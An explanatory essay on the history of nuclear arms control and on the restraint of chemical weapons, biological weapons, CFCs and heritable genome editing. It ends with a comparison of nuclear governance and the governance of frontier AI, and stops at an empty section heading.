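In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth. Voters rarely notice a disaster that a government prevents, but this harm was already happening and could reach any family.

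Negotiations for a complete ban on testing stalled over underground explosions, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In May, according to Papers Past's *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban*, Kennedy warned that without an agreement soon "the genie is out of the bottle". That summer the two governments and Britain put the dispute aside and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. In *The President's News Conference* of 12 September (Kennedy, 1963), he asked the Senate to approve the treaty for the sake of "our children and children's children". The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

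The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, underground, where they alarmed the public less. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In a June 1963 speech that Vaynman reproduces, Kennedy had also hoped that a ban would help deal with "the further spread of nuclear arms". The treaty probably helped only a little, since a country can build a simple uranium bomb without testing it, as South Africa did.

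### The superpowers' shared interest

After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union had a stronger reason to work together to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. American officials worried that an ally with its own weapons might draw the United States into a war. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to gain control of such weapons. Once Washington dropped the plan, the two governments could agree on a text.

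The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that tested one before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India objected that the treaty divided the world into two permanent classes.

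The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is unequal, but it helps countries that would rather go without the bomb as long as their neighbors do too, because inspections can reassure each of them that the others are not building one. It is much weaker against a government that wants the bomb regardless. Any member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. The treaty also sets no deadline for the five nuclear powers it recognizes to disarm.

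### Protecting allies and threatening them

Some of the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on the United States to defend them. This reduced their need for nuclear weapons and let Washington threaten to withdraw its protection if they tried to build them. South Korea, for example, began a secret weapons program after President Nixon withdrew 20,000 American troops in 1971, because its government feared that more would leave. It also arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but canceled the purchase in early 1976 after American officials warned that South Korea's whole relationship with the United States was at stake. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, who worked for the CIA, revealed Taiwan's weapons program.

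The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that threats of sanctions are more effective than they look. Countries that depend on the United States tend to give in early or never start a nuclear weapons program, so governments mostly end up imposing sanctions on the countries least likely to change course.

The United States also tolerated nuclear programs when it had other priorities. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment program, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 it agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid. It had stopped pressing Israel about its nuclear program in 1969, on the understanding that Israel would not test or announce a weapon.

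### Selling the means to make a bomb

A country that refuses to export dangerous equipment may lose the order to a competitor. Reactor makers faced this collective-action problem in the 1970s, when domestic orders were too few to keep their factories busy. To win larger contracts, some offered buyers plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. American companies could not match the offer because their government did not let them export enrichment or reprocessing plants. President Carter pressed West Germany to cancel the deal in 1977. It refused, but promised to sign no more contracts for reprocessing plants. Brazil's debts and the program's technical problems did more than Carter to limit the deal. Brazil finished only one of the reactors, in 2000, and never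 built the reprocessing plant. Meanwhile, its armed forces secretly developed a different enrichment method. Civilian presidents later brought that work under control, and in 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

In 1974 France signed a contract to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. The United States offered Pakistan fighter-bombers if it gave up the plant, threatened to cut aid if it did not, and pressed France as well. France pulled out in 1978, after its engineers had handed over most of the plans. By then Pakistan had found another way to make material for a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company, had brought home centrifuge designs, and European manufacturers sold Pakistan many of the parts. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

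India's test had already persuaded the main exporters that they needed common rules. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and in 1978 an enlarged Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines. Members agreed to sell listed items only under safeguards and to show restraint with enrichment and reprocessing technology. A supplier that refused a sale could now be more confident that others would refuse it too. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the equipment it bought. But the rules are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner and a market.

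### How the superpowers cut their arsenals

While these measures slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, existing arsenals kept growing. The Soviet-American agreements of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers, but both sides could still fit several warheads to one missile. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by 83%, to about 12,187.

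Protest influenced the first step. When NATO planned to put new American missiles in Western Europe, hundreds of thousands of people marched against them. Partly to calm this opposition, President Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of the same class. Some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, but NATO began to deploy the missiles the next year. Voters in Britain, West Germany and the United States kept governments that supported the deployment.

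Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, accepted almost the same offer two years later. He wanted to spend less on arms and reform the economy, and by then Reagan had become more open about his fear of nuclear war. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces the line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address. The American and Soviet governments repeated it together in November 1985. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 of them. A second treaty, START I, cut long-range weapons from 1991.

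Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction in nuclear arsenals happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War, although officials tend to credit recent arms control agreements. Some of it required no treaty. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without arranging inspections. Commerce also helped, because under a 1993 agreement the United States bought uranium from about 20,000 dismantled Soviet warheads and sold it as fuel for power stations.

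### Where things stood in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. Russia wants any wider deal to cover Britain and France, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

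After the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would keep to its main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In February both sides agreed that talks should start quickly, but at the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that they had not begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

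The loss of the treaty also makes restraint harder to verify. Kristensen and Korda (*World nuclear forces*, 2026) used to get official figures on deployed weapons from Russian and US treaty declarations, but now have to rely on estimates. They calculate that the number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than all nine nuclear-armed countries are adding new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

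The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats say that the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier draft's condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Negotiators had already weakened the text in other ways, including by dropping a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

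The failure does not end the treaty, which still binds its 191 members. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks the conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, since a regional dispute also caused the deadlock in 2015 and in 2022. The fighting over Iran may damage the treaty more than the lack of an agreed document. *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement before the attacks, but other governments may still notice that the United States bombed Iran, which stayed in the treaty, and not North Korea, which left it and built weapons.

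Restraint on testing is also fragile. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a full nuclear test this century, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing to resume, although his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. In May, the draft that NPT members failed to adopt still mentioned the risk that Russia, China or the United States would resume testing.

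### Wisdom, self-interest or luck?

People who credit wise governance can point to institutions that have outlasted the motives behind them. Moscow's fear of a West German bomb was a major reason for the NPT, yet Germany remains bound by the treaty decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. Some countries also renounced nuclear weapons without an American promise to defend them. Sweden, for example, was neutral and had done serious weapons research before it signed the treaty in 1968.

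Great-power interests explain much of how nonproliferation rules were enforced. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their weapons programs, tolerated Israel's weapons, put the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's program, and later won India an exemption from nuclear export rules. A government applying the rules for everyone's long-term benefit would have been more consistent. Self-interest still benefited most countries, because they are safer with fewer nuclear powers. Without the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers would also have found it much harder to show which countries were breaking their promises.

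Even with few nuclear powers, the weapons could still have been used again. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral prohibition on their use developed after 1945. She points to wars such as Vietnam, where the United States did not use nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Fear of Soviet retaliation may explain part of this restraint, and public support for the taboo seems conditional. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical attack on a terrorist laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred a nuclear strike if conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half preferred it if it was twice as likely to succeed.

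Near-accidents are the best evidence that luck played a part. In January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. These cases can be read as safeguards working, since something stopped the disaster each time, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that extra safety devices can add complexity and cause new failures.

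The absence of nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of one had been 1% every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years would have been 46% (0.99^77). At 3% a year, it would have been about 10%. The peaceful outcome is therefore strong evidence against a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from it whether the danger was well managed or the world ran a 1% risk each year and was lucky. Near-accidents are weaker evidence about why so few countries built the bomb. They do suggest why it mattered that so few did, since every new arsenal brings its own bombers, warning systems and false alarms.

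## What decided whether other dangerous technologies were restrained?

The nuclear record alone cannot show which conditions make restraint possible, because alliances, inspections, export rules and public fear were all present at the same time. Governments and scientists have also tried to restrain chemical weapons, biological weapons, gases that destroy the ozone layer, and genetic changes that children inherit, with widely varying success. Five factors might explain the differences: how useful the technology is to armies, how much companies can earn from it, whether good substitutes exist, how easily outsiders can detect cheating, and how much pressure the public applies.

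### Was anyone tempted?

An unbuilt technology is not evidence of restraint if nobody wanted it. The physicist Edward Teller once proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States never built it, but had little use for it because it could already destroy any city. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists Teller's bomb among many abandoned or delayed technologies, along with nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

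Some examples of restraint look weak. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But petrol cars also had a longer range, so buyers may have just chosen the better product. The United States gave up a plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

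Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, but he thinks people usually underestimate restraint. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, forget the ones that nobody built, and tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He may be right even if some cases on his list weren't really restraint, since the list could also miss many that were. Its length is therefore weak evidence of how common restraint is.

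The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight), and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. According to the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The group also points out that regulators have a reason to refuse, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful.

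Its main caveat is that perhaps no one had a strong incentive to develop the technologies in its cases, because a technology can be worth trillions to the world but very little to any company that could develop it. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID vaccines might have made the vaccines available to the public a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned more.

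AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists ozone-depleting gases, human genetic engineering, and chemical and biological weapons as plausible cases of restraint despite incentives, though the group has not investigated them. People did have an incentive to use most of these technologies, since armies stockpiled the weapons and companies sold the gases for decades. The incentive is least certain for heritable genetic changes, which few people have tried to sell.

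### Chemical weapons

Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but let countries keep stockpiles, and many reserved the right to retaliate. In the Second World War, Germany and the Allies had large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Each side feared retaliation, and masks and changing winds made gas unreliable against trained soldiers. It was more effective against people without protection. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, and in 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with it in Halabja.

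The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It requires members to destroy their stockpiles and forbids them to make new ones, as Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance by watching the destruction of weapons and visiting civilian plants. The rules are strictest for the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. Members may make only tiny amounts of the nerve agent sarin. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics, so companies may produce it in bulk if they report their production and admit inspectors.

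Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. This arrangement, called managed access, partly addresses the problem Coe and Vaynman described, that inspectors may see too much. It has had little testing, because no government demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

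The main American chemical trade association helped negotiators design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it, although Olson's argument might suggest that companies would fight a treaty that opened their plants to inspectors. The association's members earned almost nothing from weapons, and Iraq's use of Western chemicals had embarrassed the industry. They also wanted to protect their exports, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

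On 7 July 2023, a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical munition in any declared stockpile. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. The United States finished 11 years after the final deadline, partly because people living near the depots opposed burning the weapons.

Inspectors can verify the destruction of a declared stockpile much more easily than they can find a hidden one. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, after sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Since the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have cooperated. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States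 Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain welcomed the verified destruction of 42 Syrian munitions that August.

Britain also called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It blames Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack in England that killed a bystander, Dawn Sturgess, and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It says Russia very probably killed Navalny with another toxin in 2024. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

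In Ukraine the main dispute is about tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 uses of riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals by Russian forces since 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, laboratories approved by the OPCW found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, and 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. The samples don't show who put the gas there, so the governments want the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Russia's envoy called the accusations groundless and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

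The other members have penalized Russia diplomatically. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Some members probably voted against Russia because of the invasion as a whole. Even so, Russia denies using chemical weapons and does not claim a right to use them, which suggests that the ban still affects what governments will defend in public.

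### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to add much to a nuclear arsenal, and that a cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto.

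The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. A former leader of the program, Ken Alibek, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped, but the treaty gave it no way to prove that.

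Checking compliance with a ban on biological weapons would have been difficult in any case. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, but living organisms multiply, so a small sample can be enough to restart a program. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can also use much of the same equipment.

Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. The American drug industry's main association had opposed routine visits to its members' plants. A visitor who saw how a company made a drug, or took away one of its microbes, might learn a secret far more valuable than any at an ordinary chemical plant.

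The industry's objections appeared among the government's reasons, but it is hard to say how much they mattered. Defense officials had their own secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed American biodefense projects that some experts thought came close to breaking the convention, and inspectors might have asked about them. The Bush administration was also skeptical of arms control generally and might have rejected the protocol even if every drug company had supported it.

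Members did not return to the subject in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 session ended without the final report it was supposed to adopt. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text, including almost all of the passage on what verification discussions should cover. That passage sets an agenda for more talks, so even full agreement on it would not authorize inspections.

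The sharpest dispute is about trade. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help someone make a weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's next session as 7–11 December 2026, the last five working days of its mandate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

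### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Companies used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, stable and not poisonous. Americans soon bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them.

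DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed further limits for years. In September 1986, after British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, the company publicly supported an international limit. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

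One explanation is that scientific evidence persuaded DuPont. In the 1970s the company had promised to stop production if research showed that CFCs were a danger to health. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and nine days after that DuPont changed its policy. This explanation fits the timing very well, but it does not account for the company's earlier shift in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole.

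Maxwell and Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity with many producers. Substitutes would sell for several times as much, and only a few companies had the research to make them, so DuPont would have an advantage in the new market. The company also worried about new limits in the United States, which a lawsuit by environmentalists had forced the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too.

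These explanations are compatible. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, because customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs were still legal. It resumed serious work in 1986. The prospect of regulation was a large part of why companies looked for a substitute, so it is misleading to say that politicians could act only because industry had already found one. Changing its position was also easier for DuPont because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

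The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

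Other countries had less to gain, and a company could move production to one that had not joined the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that trade restrictions solved this problem. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

A simple example shows how this can make joining worthwhile. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs each of them 21 units more than it gains, and each loses 1 unit of trade for every country on the other side of the treaty. If k other countries have already joined, a country compares:

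cost of joining = 21 + (99 − k)

cost of staying out = k

A country loses less by joining than by staying out once more than 60 others have joined. The first country to join would lose 120 units. The last would lose 99 by staying out but only 21 by joining. Each country therefore wants to do what the majority does, and the difficulty is getting enough countries to join to reach that tipping point. The protocol protected early members by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

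Barrett adds that the threat to restrict trade was credible. Governments often hesitate to restrict trade because it hurts them too, but these restrictions also kept CFC production from moving abroad, so members had their own reason to enforce them, though they hardly ever had to. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to pay their extra costs through a fund, after which China and India joined. Trade restrictions alone might not have persuaded them, since both had large domestic markets.

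Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and later amendments turned the planned cuts into a nearly complete phase-out. In a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Scientists have also been able to detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

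### Genetic engineering

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists largely complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few of the riskiest experiments stayed off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding, then relaxed them as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

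Asilomar is a good example of cautious adoption, but the sacrifice was small. The pause lasted seven months, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, did not yet exist. Scientists who complied also had reason to hope Congress would leave them alone. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was beginning to apply the new genetics to its secret weapons program.

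Restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted longer. Editing a sick adult's blood cells changes only that patient, but a change to an embryo can pass to all later generations, who cannot consent. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him because the editing was imprecise and there are much safer ways to avoid HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 had exceptions. No country explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used budget laws to keep regulators from considering any application to do it.

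Part of this restraint may reflect a lack of demand. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have doctors test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would add something only in the rare cases where every embryo would have the disease. The larger market would be parents who want to reduce their children's ordinary risk of illness or change other traits, but scientists don't yet know how to do that reliably.

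Some investors think this will change. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded Manhattan Genomics to work on correcting disease in embryos. Another American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promised to study safety before attempting a pregnancy. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at places where the law might permit such an attempt, such as the United Arab Emirates. These ventures put the norm under commercial pressure that it did not face in 2018.

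Other companies want the restraint to continue. In May 2025 a trade association for makers of gene and cell therapies joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium. The association's members treat existing patients, so they gain little from edited babies and could suffer if a scandal turned the public against all gene therapy. Like the chemical companies in the 1990s, they can support a ban on something they do not sell.

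### Comparing the cases

The table gives a rough judgment of each factor at the time when governments or scientists were deciding what to do.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Limited against protected troops | Doubtful for nuclear powers, though Soviet leaders disagreed | Very little | None so far |
| Commercial value | Little in weapons, a lot in related chemicals | None in weapons, a great deal in related drugs | Moderate | Small, perhaps large later |
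| Substitutes | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Expensive at first, then good | Embryo testing for most inherited diseases |
| Ease of verification | Good for stockpiles, poor for small attacks | Poor | Good, even from outside a country | Poor, since fertility clinics work in private |
| Public pressure | Strong after attacks | Widespread disgust, but little attention to the treaty | Strong, especially in the United States | Strong after 2018 |
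| Outcome | Declared stocks gone, some use continues | Ban without inspections, massive Soviet cheating | Nearly complete phase-out | Broad ban, one known violator, new companies |

Chemical and biological weapons are the most useful comparison because they are similar in many ways. People find both repulsive, and neither offered the United States much that its other weapons did not. But only the chemical treaty has inspectors, most likely because inspections could reveal more about chemical weapons while exposing fewer company and military secrets. This difference partly explains industry's attitude, so verification and business support are not fully independent causes.

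The CFC case is the strongest evidence here that elected governments can make long-term policy. Politicians accepted costs over the next few years to prevent cancers over the following century. It helped that the costs were modest, the ozone hole was visible, and a dominant producer could sell the replacement. Trade restrictions then gave reluctant countries a reason to join even if they weren't concerned about future generations. The biological weapons treaty had no comparable penalty for staying out or for cheating.

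Public pressure seems better at starting negotiations than at maintaining rules. The ozone hole and the attacks in Iraq gave governments a reason to act, but inspectors, air measurements and trade rules have kept working when few voters were paying attention. Restraint on heritable gene editing has depended more on professional disapproval and national laws, which have worked while almost nobody had a financial reason to defy them.

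With four cases and five factors, any ranking of the factors is uncertain. The cases are also limited as evidence because, by the time of each agreement, few of the governments and companies that had to give something up thought they could not do without it. The Soviet Union did value biological weapons, and it kept them. Maas finds that states and companies have most often held back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In Verfassungsblog, he judges these features weak or missing in AI, which already earns money at each stage of its development. AI Impacts adds that the danger from nuclear waste grows with the number of power plants, so rules that most people obey remove most of the danger, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger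 everyone.

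## Does the nuclear record apply to AI, and what have states agreed so far?

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that AI systems more capable than people would probably need oversight from something like the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Whether AI policy can borrow from nuclear history depends on how closely nuclear weapons resemble frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

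| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an agreement about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds them | Governments | Mostly private companies | Mostly harder |
| Civilian value | None in a warhead, some in its fuel | Very large, from the same systems | Harder |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier, at least for now |
| Visibility of tests | Explosions that instruments detect from abroad | Calculations inside a data center | Harder |
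| Speed of change | Slow after the 1950s | New models every few months | Harder |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A model is a file | Harder |

Private ownership of AI should make restraint easier in one way, because a government can restrain a company by ordinary law without giving up a weapon of its own. But Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them. Reis cites Farrell and Newman's account of the internet, in which the United States chose to privatize the network and use it for surveillance rather than regulate it with other countries.

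AI's civilian value is a bigger obstacle. The American consultants of 1946 struggled with the overlap between fuel for power stations and fuel for bombs, but warheads themselves had no civilian use. The same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it. A ban would therefore sacrifice civilian benefits, and inspectors would have no separate military object to look for.

Chips are the best reason to hope that AI can be governed, because their production is much more concentrated than uranium mining. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But a country can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military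 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China is also building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is many years behind, but if it catches up, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply.

Satellite images can show a large data center and its power lines but not what its chips are calculating. Copying is harder still to control. Tran (2026) reports in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by only five to twelve months on standard tests. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and show inspectors the uranium, but a government that deletes an AI model cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

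### An agency with inspectors

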